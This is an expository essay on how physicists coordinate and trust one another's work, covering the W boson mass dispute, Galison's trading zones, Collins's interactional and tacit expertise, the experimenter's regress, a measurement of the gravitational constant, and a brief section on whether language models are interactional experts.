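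Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar (2026), in *Mass and Width of the W Boson*, give the position as of May 2026:

| Source | Mass in MeV |
|---|---|
| LEP experiments combined | 80,376 ± 33 |
| D0 | 80,383 ± 23 |
| LHCb | 80,354 ± 32 |
| ATLAS | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 |
| CMS | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |
| World average, without CDF | 80,362.5 ± 7.7 |
| CDF | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |

A working group with experts from all the proton-collider experiments, including CDF, had tried to explain the disagreement. It adjusted the results to a common theory and worked out which uncertainties they shared. *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements* (Amoroso and Andari, 2024) reported that the average without CDF still differed from CDF's value by 3.6 sigma. After adding the new ATLAS and CMS results, the group found in 2026 that the probability of the measurements being compatible was 0.06% with CDF and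 96.9% without it. Physicists now use the average that leaves CDF out, for example in *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (2026).

Dumé (2026), in *New W boson mass measurement agrees with Standard Model predictions*, writes that CMS has refuted CDF. That is probably right, but this check, which also came from outside, has been less complete than the others. It showed that something was wrong, but no one has identified a fault in CDF's analysis comparable to OPERA's loose connector.

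The other experiments may also share an error. The known shared errors add little to the uncertainty of the average, which is 7.7 MeV and would be about 7.5 MeV if the five results were independent. The difference is small mainly because CMS carries more than half of the weight. Neither figure would include an unrecognised error. The LEP experiments collided electrons with positrons, so they avoided the problem of modelling the proton, but their result is too imprecise to decide the matter. It differs from CDF's by only about 1.7 sigma.

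*Electroweak physics and long-lived particles at LHCb* (2026) points out that theoretical models are difficult to replace after a measurement because they are built into each analysis. LHCb has therefore tried measuring the muons' momentum distribution first, without assuming the shape of the W signal, and then extracting the W mass separately. Physicists could then update the theory without repeating the experimental work. So far LHCb has tested the method on data from two weeks in 2017.

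## How specialists who cannot do each other's work coordinate

If LHCb publishes the muons' momentum distribution separately from the W mass, theorists can use the distribution without knowing how to run the detector. Large collaborations depend on many such exchanges between people who could not do each other's jobs. The historian Peter Galison argues that specialists coordinate by building simplified shared languages that cover only what a joint task requires. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that some people learn to speak another specialty's language fluently without learning to do its work.

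### Trading zones

Galison described physics as three subcultures (theorists, experimenters and instrument makers), each with its own skills, meetings and standards of proof. As he recalls in *Trading with the Enemy*, this description made it hard to explain how the three groups worked together. Philosophers influenced by Thomas Kuhn thought of rival theories as separate languages with no full translation between them, and Galison's account seemed to put several such languages inside one science.

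The solution came from linguists who study border regions. People who want to trade but have no common language often develop a pidgin, with a small vocabulary and a regular grammar. If they keep extending it, it can become a creole, a language rich enough for children to grow up speaking. Galison calls a setting where scientific groups coordinate this way a trading zone. The traders have to agree on the exchange, but not on what the goods mean. A statuette may be a religious object to the trader who gives it up and a decoration to the one who receives it.

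In the 1960s, the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell used such a simplified language in a textbook on quantum field theory, with one volume for experimenters and another for theorists. The experimenters' volume gives rules for calculating how likely a particle process is by drawing certain diagrams, turning them into a formula, and integrating. The theorists' volume contains the proofs and explores where the rules fail. Readers of the experimenters' volume can use the rules without knowing why they hold, though it is no easier, since some of its calculations are longer than the proofs.

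A trading zone can begin when two groups of specialists compare a single number. By 1990, two Norwegian mathematicians had used a computer to count curves of a certain kind in a geometric space, and got 2,682,549,425. String theorists, using methods the mathematicians found incomprehensible, got 317,206,375. The mathematicians then found an error in their program, and the corrected program gave the string theorists' number. Neither group could have reviewed the other's work, but they could compare answers, and because their methods had so little in common, the agreement was strong evidence that the number was right. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

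### The Monte Carlo method

In *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone*, Galison presents the Monte Carlo method, a way of calculating with random numbers, as a case of a pidgin that grew into a creole. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the method in the 1940s. They needed to know how neutrons spread through a bomb, but they could not measure this in enough detail, and the equations were too hard to solve. The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann proposed following simulated neutrons one at a time, letting chance decide what happened to each, and counting the outcomes.

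In von Neumann's scheme, the probability that a neutron travels a distance d without hitting anything is

λ = 10^(−fd)

where f depends on the material and the neutron's speed. The computer picks λ at random between 0 and 1 and solves for the distance:

d = −log₁₀(λ)/f

Suppose f is 0.2 per centimetre. If the computer picks λ = 0.5, the neutron travels about 1.5 cm before a collision, and if it picks λ = 0.01, the neutron travels 10 cm. Over many neutrons, short and long flights occur in the right proportions. After each flight, the computer uses given probabilities to determine whether the nucleus scatters the neutron, absorbs it or splits.

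Von Neumann generated the random numbers by squaring an eight-digit number, keeping the middle eight digits, and repeating the process. With four digits, for example, 1234 squared is 01522756, which gives 5227, and repeating the step gives 3215. The numbers were not really random, because the first determines all the rest and the sequence must eventually repeat. Von Neumann required only that the digits occur about equally often and that numbers up to eight places apart show no correlation. He called such a sequence "random for practical purposes".

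People who used the Monte Carlo method disagreed about what it was and when to use it. Gilbert King, an industrial chemist, thought that a simulation of dye spreading through a tube was closer to nature than the usual differential equation, because the dye moves at random. Statisticians saw the method as a familiar kind of sampling. The applied mathematicians John Hammersley and Keith Morton wrote in 1954 that people should use it only as a last resort, and then with as little randomness as possible.

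These specialists could still work together because they shared a set of procedures. They all learned how to produce and test random numbers, and how to reduce the scatter in the results. Suppose only ten of a thousand simulated neutrons get through a reactor's shield. The statistical uncertainty on that count is about √10, or 32% of the count. A programmer can send extra neutrons towards the shield and then correct for the extra ones, which gives a more precise answer for the same computing time. A chemist and a bomb designer could discuss this technique without agreeing on whether nature is random. Galison calls these shared procedures a pidgin. By the 1960s, the field had its own journals, experts and theorems, and people could spend a career in it, so he calls it a creole.

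Galison defends the use of linguistics here by arguing that algebra and computer code are also languages, with rules for combining symbols. A sceptic could describe all this as people sharing a useful technique, but Galison replies that "collaboration" is only a label for what needs explaining. The comparison with a pidgin is useful because it makes a historian ask what each side contributed and what it left out, although it doesn't show that scientific pidgins develop as spoken ones do.

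### What the groups at the LHC hand over

The event generators and detector simulation used in the Higgs search are Monte Carlo programs, so particle physicists still use this creole. They also use simpler languages. Galison notes that when LHC experimenters talk to engineers, they leave out the Higgs boson and discuss the gas in the detectors, how often circuits fail, and how well components withstand radiation.

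Within an analysis, much of the exchange consists of numbers. In round figures, the number of two-photon Higgs events that ATLAS expected in 2012 was

Higgs bosons produced × share that decay to two photons × share that pass the selection

≈ 200,000 × 0.0023 × 0.4 ≈ 184

which is close to the collaboration's own figure of about 190. Theorists supply the rate at which collisions should produce Higgs bosons, and the share that decay to two photons. Other specialists measure how many collisions took place. Photon and trigger experts work out the share that pass. The analysis team can multiply these numbers without being able to derive any of them.

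Each number also comes with an uncertainty. A physicist who combines the two-photon result with other searches has to follow common rules for combining uncertainties, such as varying shared parameters together, but does not have to know how a calorimeter works.

A simplified exchange can also leave out something the recipient needs. An error bar won't show, for example, that a correction fails for the rare collisions one analysis depends on. BICEP2's dust map was a worse case, because the team had a slide but no one who could explain the data behind it.

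Specialists can also coordinate around shared objects. In the early twentieth century, amateur collectors in California gathered plants and animals, and professionals in different fields used the specimens for different purposes. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer called such things boundary objects. Galison regards them as a limiting case of a trading zone, in which people share the objects but no important rules for combining them.

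### Unequal trade

One objection to Galison's account is that it hides differences of power, because the word "trade" suggests a voluntary deal between equals. Galison answers with the case of wartime radar. Before the Second World War, American radio engineers had much less prestige than theoretical physicists. During the war, physicists controlled the American radar programme, but they could not design the equipment without the engineers' experience.

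Julian Schwinger, one of the physicists, learned from the engineers to replace a complicated component with a simpler equivalent circuit, which gives the same output for the same input. After the war, he applied this approach to the quantum theory of light and electrons, which kept producing infinite answers. By ignoring details that didn't affect the final result, he helped to obtain finite, precise predictions. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga also said that his radar work in Japan had influenced his work on the theory. Some linguists think that in a pidgin the weaker group often supplies the grammar and the stronger group the vocabulary. Galison suspects that something similar happened here, with the engineers supplying methods of calculation and the physicists the terms.

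The example shows that ideas can travel from a weaker group to a stronger one, but not that the weaker group is treated fairly. Schwinger and Tomonaga won Nobel Prizes, but Galison's account does not name the engineers who taught them. Collins, Evans and Michael Gorman address power more directly in a paper summarised in Cardiff University's *Publications*. They ask whether the groups in a trading zone cooperate freely or under coercion, and whether they end up with one culture or several. Only one of the four possible combinations involves people voluntarily developing a new language.

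Cooperation in ATLAS is partly voluntary and partly required. Photon specialists and analysts may develop a shared vocabulary because it helps them both, but newcomers must do technical work to become authors. Hardware experts also have a weaker bargaining position than analysts, whose work is more visible to outsiders, even though the analysts could not do their own work without them.

Instead of building a new language, specialists can learn another discipline's language from within, as a second native language. Montuschi (2025) contrasts the two approaches in *Scientific collaboration*, and Collins and Evans focus on people who take the second.

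### Judging work one cannot do

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a specialty, while interactional expertise is fluency in its language without that ability. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, stress that the language includes much that practitioners never spell out, so an outsider has to learn it by spending a long time talking with them. Someone who reads a clear explanation of the science may feel they understand it but be unable to continue an argument about it.

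They distinguish between what a group needs to develop a language and what one person needs to learn it. There would be no language of tennis if nobody played, but someone who has never held a racket could learn it from players. They propose that such a person could, in principle, become as fluent as any player, so that no test using language alone could tell them apart. They present this as a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

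Collins's own experience suggested the idea. He first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences. He could not do their calculations or help build their instruments, but he found he could argue with them. In 2000, he had a heated discussion with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, about whether the project needed more research on a prototype with 40-metre arms.

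Barish argued that it did not. He said the prototype had already reached the noise level that LIGO needed, and LIGO's 4-kilometre arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique LIGO would need, which sends light back into the instrument to strengthen the beam. It had not. Barish agreed that the new configuration could bring new kinds of noise, but said this would be technical noise, which takes hard work to remove but is not a fundamental obstacle.

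Collins had found a gap in the argument, although he could not calculate the noise or show whether Barish was right to dismiss technical noise so lightly. He had help, because he based his case on the doubts of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. The exchange is a fair example of what a convener or project leader can do with work outside their own specialty. They can ask what has changed since the last test and which assumption the answer depends on, and they can tell whether a reply meets the objection. This takes more understanding than outlining the work, but less than checking it.

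Directors of large projects often have to make technical decisions about sciences they have never contributed to. Collins and Gary Sanders discussed this problem in interviews with two directors. According to Cardiff University's summary, they concluded that the directors use interactional expertise together with referred expertise, which is experience of doing research in another field. For example, someone who has built a particle detector may recognise an overconfident schedule for a gravitational-wave detector without knowing much about its mirrors.

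It is therefore hard to say how much a director's judgement owes to fluency alone. Collins and Evans leave open whether managers are mainly interactional experts or contributory experts drawing on another field. They say it doesn't seem to matter much, but it matters to anyone deciding whether a leader needs a research background. Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds the distinction fruitful but complains of inconsistencies and unnecessary vagueness in how Collins and Evans use it.

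Leaders also need to know whom to take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves were disputed, published a paper linking his results to bursts of gamma rays. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) reports that he asked physicists about the paper and found that nobody else had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so far that they ignored it, although it looked respectable and, in 2015, passed the automatic screening of a physics preprint server.

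Collins calls this skill domain-specific discrimination. It saves specialists much time, but a community that ignores someone's papers will also be slow to notice if one of them is right. The skill also fades without regular contact. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in 2015, Collins saved 104 emails from the first two days, sent by 45 people, of whom he knew only about 20. He thought that a few years earlier he would have known about 40 and been better able to tell which arguments mattered.

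### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. A judge who has a particular expertise or experience sends written questions to two hidden people, one who shares it and one who pretends to, and tries to tell which is which. People who have spent years talking with the target group should be better at pretending than people who have not.

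In 2004 they began with colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. Colour-blind people grow up among people who constantly talk about colours, so they should be able to pass as having normal colour vision. Most people without perfect pitch have seldom discussed it with anyone who has it, so they should fail to pass as having it. In these small trials, as predicted, judges could pick out the pretenders without perfect pitch but not the colour-blind ones.

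Later experiments compared blind people pretending to be sighted with sighted people pretending to be blind. The blind participants did much better, presumably because they hear sighted people talk every day, while few sighted people spend much time with blind people. The result surprised Collins and Evans, who had expected that language would not be enough in this case.

In the best-known test, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered by email. Nine other physicists then compared the two sets of answers, knowing that one was from Collins. Seven could not tell which was which, and two chose Collins as the real physicist. The blog post *faking versus making* exaggerates this result, saying that all but one of the judges chose Collins.

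Nine judges are too few to show that Collins was indistinguishable from a physicist. If each had had a 28% chance of correctly identifying him, all nine would still have failed to do so about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.28)⁹ ≈ 0.05

The nine judges also all read the same two sets of answers, so their verdicts were not independent. Unusually poor answers from the one real physicist could have misled all of them. The questions excluded mathematics, and someone edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. These rules suit a test of understanding expressed in words, but they also exclude much of what physicists do.

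In 2015 Collins repeated the test with eight new questions and more people. Markers saw the answers in random order and gave each one 1 to 4 points, so totals could range from 8 to 32. The table gives the average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
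| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The gravitational-wave physicists scored Collins two points below their colleagues and six points above the astronomers. Three physicists are too few to show how much such scores normally vary, so the two-point gap means little. The six-point gap is more striking. The astronomers were practising scientists who worked near the specialists and heard their seminars, but this had not made them fluent.

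The marking is closer to a convener's work because it involves judging other people's answers. Collins's marks separated the specialists from the other groups by at least ten points, while the two social scientists with no background in the subject gave everyone nearly the same mark. Collins later asked two physicists from another university to mark the answers, and one of them did hardly better than chance. So even good physicists in a large collaboration may be unable to tell a sound answer from a plausible one in someone else's specialty.

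Collins also wrongly thought the specialists had made a mistake on a question about why physicists might build a detector underground. He believed the main benefit was to escape changes in gravity caused by moving air. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. A leader who has lost touch with a field may remain as fluent and confident as before while relying on outdated reasons.

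None of these tests shows that language alone produced the understanding. Collins spent years around the instruments as well as the people. Rodrigo Ribeiro studied three interpreters who had spent more than 30 years helping a Japanese steel company transfer its technology to Brazil. They became fluent in steel-making, but they had also spent a lot of time close to the work. Collins and Evans reply that people who get closer to the practice usually hear more of the talk too, so such cases do little to show which of the two matters.

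They admit that their conjecture is hard to prove or disprove. Someone who fails may not have had enough conversation, and someone who passes may have learned something from watching the work.

### How the two accounts fit together

Galison accepts that outsiders can learn to talk like physicists, but sees this as another case of simplified language. Physicists chatting over lunch leave out the mathematics and the details of the apparatus, and in his view Collins learned this reduced version. Collins and Evans think Collins learned the real language of the field and lacked only the practice. The tests cannot settle the disagreement, because their rules exclude the mathematics that would distinguish the reduced language from the full one.

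The accounts also suit different jobs. A physicist who takes a photon efficiency from another group usually needs only the number, its uncertainty and the rules for using it. A reviewer deciding whether to believe that number needs to know what the specialists argue about and which of their worries are serious. Simplified exchanges take so little effort that they can link every group in ATLAS. Collins needed most of a decade to acquire interactional expertise in one field, and it began to fade when he stopped going to meetings. A convener can have it for a few neighbouring subjects at most, so the collaboration needs people whose areas of fluency overlap.

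### Are language models interactional experts?

A language model learns from words and does not build detectors, so it looks like an obvious candidate for interactional expertise. A current model would probably do well on the written questions Collins answered. In 2007, the philosopher Evan Selinger challenged Collins to show how something without a body could become fluent in any language. Language models now seem to meet that challenge, and their fluency fits Collins's view that an individual can learn a language without sharing the bodies or practices of the people who created it.

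In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) doubts that language models understand as people do. Collins acknowledges startling improvements in how they handle language, and accepts that they may keep up with changing knowledge by learning from the internet, but notes that they produce fabrications as fluently as facts. Collins traces this to how they learn. People acquire their sense of what to believe by growing up in a society, and scientists by joining a community that corrects them. A model learns from text first, and its developers try to align it with accepted standards afterwards.

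This is awkward for Collins, because if passing a written test is evidence that a sociologist understands gravitational-wave physics, it should also be evidence that a model does. He can reply that he and Evans never required passing the test for interactional expertise or defined it that way, and that everyone knew his own answers drew on years of conversation. But a physicist who wants help judging an analysis may care more about how often an adviser is right than about how the adviser learned the subject.

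In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne compare how language models gather information with how physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. Physicists learn whom to take seriously largely by talking to one another, and most of that talk never reaches the internet. A collaboration could give a model its emails and meeting records, but Collins had the emails in 2015 and still could not interpret many of them because he did not know the people who wrote them.

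Collins has written about Weber's paper so often that a model could have learned the verdict from his books, so the paper is no longer a good test of whether a model can make this kind of judgement. A fairer test would use a recent paper that specialists ignore for reasons they have discussed only among themselves.

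## Tacit knowledge and the difficulty of repeating an experiment

Collins learned gravitational-wave physics by talking to physicists, who told him much that was not in their papers. Physicists also know things that they never say to anyone. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down or cannot write down. The idea comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who used riding a bicycle as an example.

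A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn brings the bicycle upright again. At speed v and lean angle θ, the turn that just balances the lean has a radius of

r = v²/(g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second and leaning by 5 degrees needs a turn with a radius of about 29 metres. At twice the speed, the radius is about 117 metres. Cyclists manage this without knowing the formula, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

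In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. People could put relational tacit knowledge into words but haven't, because they want to keep it secret or don't realise that the reader needs it. A cook writing a recipe may not mention soaking the beans, for instance, because he assumes everyone does it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, as balance does. Polanyi could write down the rule for balancing a bicycle, but nobody can calculate fast enough to use it. Collins suggested that people could use it on a small asteroid, where gravity is so weak that a bicycle would fall slowly.

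Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living in that society. A cyclist riding in traffic has to know what drivers will tolerate, which is different in Amsterdam and Delhi. Even school algebra depends on such shared habits. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, points out that pupils have to know that x means the same in chalk as in ink and on any day of the week, and that no list of such rules would be complete.

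### Building a laser from the instructions

*The TEA Set* is mainly about the "transversely excited atmospheric", or TEA, laser. In the late 1960s, many laboratories wanted to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the pressure of the gas. But an electric discharge in dense gas tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, instead of energising the gas evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. Origin had its first working device in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970.

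In 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He found them by asking people at each laboratory which others they knew of. This method could have missed a laboratory that had no contact with the others and worked only from journals. Such a laboratory would count against his argument, so he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but he found no others.

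Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories in the study learned from others that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Collins counted twelve such transfers of knowledge, and in four of them someone moved for a longer stay. Most of the twelve grew out of earlier contacts, including one that began because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other laboratory.

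Every laboratory that passed on the skill of building the laser had a working one of its own. Two scientists told Collins about failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser.

Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of Origin said that a published article always shows that its authors have done something but never gives enough information for others to do it. Scientists also let visitors look around and answered their questions, but volunteered nothing. One claimed to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The British universities competed with one another and hardly cooperated. Most relied directly or indirectly on a government defence laboratory, "Grimbledon", which was too far ahead to fear them as rivals.

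In other cases, the experts did not know what mattered. One laboratory had received equations for the shape of the electrodes and believed it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the first laboratory could have saved six months and £2,000 by talking to the other British one. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. A British group outside the study built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

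Collins admits that the TEA laser was an unusually good case for his argument, because the field was so new that nobody had learned its skills as a student. A laboratory might also have reinvented the laser without help. By the time he wrote, a much more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct.

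### Twenty years of sapphire

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a more extreme case among gravitational-wave physicists. The quality factor, Q, of a material measures how long it rings after something sets it vibrating. Detectors like LIGO need mirrors with a high Q because such mirrors vibrate in a very narrow band of frequencies, so the vibration is less likely to hide a gravitational wave. From about 1980, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported Q values for sapphire that no other laboratory could reproduce.

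If a crystal vibrates f times a second, its vibration falls to 37% of its original size in a time

τ = Q/(πf)

The table applies this to the values in the dispute, for a crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second.

| Measurement | Q | Time to fall to 37% |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow, highest value | 400 million | 53 minutes |
| Best outside Moscow before summer 1999 | about 50 million | 7 minutes |
| Glasgow alone, with a Russian crystal | about 20 million | 3 minutes |
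| Glasgow with a Russian visitor, June 1999 | over 100 million | over 13 minutes |

(Collins writes that the ringing can last for tens of years, apparently because he takes Q to be a number of seconds.)

Physicists measured Q by hanging a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, making it vibrate, and timing the decay with a laser. The thread, the clamp that held it and the remaining air all drained energy, so the measured Q was lower than that of the sapphire itself:

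1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(sapphire) + 1/Q(everything else)

If the sapphire's Q was 400 million and a laboratory measured 50 million, seven eighths of the lost energy was escaping through the thread, the clamp and the air. Mistakes therefore usually made the result too low, which was a reason to take the high Russian values seriously. But cheating would have been easy, and some Western physicists did not trust the Russian group.

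Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement. In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not obtain a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow physicists spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it, without success. When they told Checkhov, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

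The Glasgow physicists kept trying because they already believed the Russian results, having seen how carefully Checkhov worked. "Occasionally you meet somebody and you just know," their leader told Collins. When Checkhov came back in 1999, the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in one week and measured a Q above 100 million. A Glasgow physicist later did the same at Stanford with no Russian present.

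Hardwig had argued that scientists need trust to use one another's results. In this case, the Glasgow group also needed trust to check a result, since it would otherwise have given up too soon. Believing a result because the scientists who reported it seem careful is risky, since they can still be wrong. But the Glasgow group used its trust only to decide how long to keep trying, and it eventually obtained its own measurement.

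The Glasgow physicists said that above all they had learned patience. They used to accept a value after getting it several times in one morning, whereas Checkhov would spend days making tiny adjustments before he believed it. He had time for this because he pumped out the chamber for about half as long as they did and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy.

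The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk, because other kinds of silk had given lower values. He greased it with pork fat or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The thread stuck and slipped if it had too little grease, and the crystal wobbled if it had too much. One Glasgow physicist judged the amount by the band of grease left on the crystal. The group found that only some people's skin produced suitable grease, and recorded in its notebooks whose grease it had used.

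Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues said that a fatty film between the thread and the crystal was important, and gave pork fat as an example. It also included a diagram with a very short thread, but readers could easily have assumed the drawing was simplified. The book did not specify which of its many details readers had to follow exactly.

Much of what Checkhov taught was what Collins later called relational tacit knowledge, and someone could now write it down. The right amount of grease is harder to describe, and knowing it may be partly somatic. Collins recommends that scientists also publish how many attempts a measurement first took and how many it still takes, so that others don't give up too early.

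### The experimenter's regress

Anyone can see whether a laser works, and the Glasgow physicists knew roughly what Q to expect. But when scientists don't know what the result should be, they can't use it to judge whether they did the experiment properly. Collins calls this problem the experimenter's regress. Scientists need a good instrument to find the right result, but they have to know the right result to tell whether the instrument is good.

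Collins's main example is Joseph Weber, who hung large aluminium bars in vacuum chambers and attached sensors to detect vibrations caused by gravitational waves. In 1969 Weber reported simultaneous pulses in bars about 1,000 km apart. Other groups built similar bars and found nothing. Physicists could not tell whether Weber's detector or his critics' detectors were bad without knowing whether strong gravitational waves existed, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins concluded that experiments alone could not settle the matter and that physicists had to reach agreement in some other way.

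To try to settle the dispute, physicists calibrated the bars with electrical pulses of known energy. The critics' method of analysis picked out these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might have a different shape, which his method would detect better. Collins accepts that this reply was possible, because calibrating a detector with artificial pulses requires assuming that they resemble the real signal.

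Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher of science, disagrees with Collins in *Experiment in Physics*, an encyclopedia article. Franklin grants that calibration guarantees nothing, but argues that it was one of several good reasons to reject Weber's claim. The critics also tried Weber's method on their own data and still found no signal. They discovered an error in his computer program that had produced false coincidences. Weber had also reported coincidences between his detector and another group's, but the groups had labelled their recordings in different time zones, so the recordings he compared were made more than four hours apart. According to Nautilus, critics also questioned whether his apparatus could produce coincidences as narrow as he claimed. Weber answered the criticisms, but other physicists did not find the answers plausible, and by 1975 they agreed that his claim was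 unsubstantiated.

Franklin's argument about Weber is stronger than Collins's. A method that finds matching pulses in recordings made four hours apart is faulty whether or not gravitational waves exist, so physicists could criticize it without knowing the right result. But not every dispute will involve a mistake that can be identified this way. Without this one, physicists would have had to rely more on calibration, and therefore on the assumption Collins pointed out.

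Physicists still make assumptions of this kind, for example when they use electrons to calibrate photon energies in the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, extends the dispute between Collins and Franklin to the collider. ATLAS physicists are in a stronger position than Weber's critics were, because they can use photons from known sources to test how well electrons stand in for photons. In the 1970s nobody had a known gravitational wave to compare with the calibration pulses.

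### Sending the instrument itself

Physicists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in Maryland tried to repeat a measurement of the gravitational constant, G, using the original apparatus instead of building a copy. G sets the strength of gravity, and measurements of it disagree by far more than their stated uncertainties. One of the highest values came from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France. BIPM sent its instrument to NIST in 2016, according to Scientific American's *One scientist’s 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity*.

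In this instrument, four heavy cylinders attract four lighter ones on a disk that hangs from a thin metal strip. In free mode, physicists let the disk turn and calculate G from the angle. In servo mode, they hold the disk still with an electric force and calculate G from the voltage they need. The NIST team replaced the disk, rewrote the software and repeated the measurement with both copper and sapphire cylinders.

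Stephan Schlamminger, who led the work, kept the analysis blind. According to NIST, a colleague altered the recorded weights of some of the cylinders by a secret number. Schlamminger was about to reveal it in 2022 when he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened the envelope containing the number in July 2024. The team's value, published in April 2026 after further analysis, was 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, against a corrected French value of 6.67554 × 10⁻¹¹. The difference is only 0.025%, but it is about ten times the uncertainty that the French team had given.

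The NIST team was much better placed than the laser builders. Besides the instrument, it had *The BIPM measurements of the Newtonian constant of gravitation, G*, a long paper the French team wrote to add details missing from its two short ones. It also had Clive Speake, who co-authored both the French and the NIST results.

NIST's own four measurements do not agree well either. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, gives these values, in units of 10⁻¹¹:

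| Cylinders | Servo mode | Free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 6.67364 | 6.67402 |
| Sapphire | 6.67264 | 6.67364 |

NIST calls the copper and sapphire results virtually identical, but Kumar calculates that the four values scatter almost three times as widely as their uncertainties allow. With both materials, the twisting force was about 1.9 trillionths of a newton-metre larger in free mode than in servo mode. That is 61 parts per million of the gravitational force on the disk with copper cylinders, and 137 parts per million with the lighter sapphire ones. Nobody knows the cause. Kumar suggests moving the heavy cylinders to change the gravitational force. If the extra force is constant, its effect on the measured value of G should halve when the gravitational force doubles.

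This puzzle doesn't explain the disagreement with the French result, because with copper cylinders NIST's value is more than 200 parts per million lower in both modes. Perhaps one team unknowingly did something that affected its result, as the Glasgow physicists did with their piano wire, or perhaps one made an ordinary mistake. The regress also applies here in a mild form, because without an accepted value of G, nobody can tell from the results which team measured it better.

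### Is the knowledge in the documents?

A collaboration like ATLAS writes down far more than the laser builders did, in internal notes, databases and millions of lines of software. When a physicist turns a judgement about what counts as a photon into code, colleagues can apply it without having the skill themselves. Collins describes a similar change in laboratory work, where people eventually package a difficult procedure so that others can carry it out routinely. Firms were already selling TEA lasers when he published his study.

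A collaboration's documents therefore contain most of what it knows about its results and the steps that produced them. They contain much less of what people need to repeat those steps under new conditions, or to notice that one has gone wrong. The code contains the final threshold for selecting photons, but probably not every threshold that failed, or the odd-looking plots that specialists have learned to ignore. Much of this knowledge is relational, so someone could write it down, but only after realising that a reader needed it. Even a published detail may not help someone who can't tell how much it matters, as Braginsky's readers found.

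Collaborations also pass on knowledge by having people work together. The technical work that ATLAS requires of newcomers lets them learn from specialists what the manuals leave out. When a student takes over an analysis, the predecessor can often still answer questions. Getting answers becomes harder after an experiment closes and the people who wrote its documents have moved on.

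## Whether a collaboration can know what no member knows

A collaboration's notes and code can outlast the people who understood them. If everyone who worked on a result has left, does the collaboration still know it? That depends on whether a collaboration can know anything in its own right. People who say that ATLAS knows the Higgs boson exists may only mean that its members know it. The controversial claim is that ATLAS itself knows it, and might also know things that none of its members knows.

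On the traditional analysis, S knows that p if three conditions hold:

- Truth: p is true.
- Belief: S believes p.
- Justification: S has good enough grounds for believing p.

Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that someone can have a justified true belief by luck and still lack knowledge, but most arguments about groups concern the three original conditions of truth, belief and justification. For ATLAS, truth raises no special problem. Belief is harder to attribute because it is normally a state of mind, and ATLAS has thousands of members but no obvious mind of its own. Justification is also a problem, because no member could check all the grounds for the Higgs discovery.

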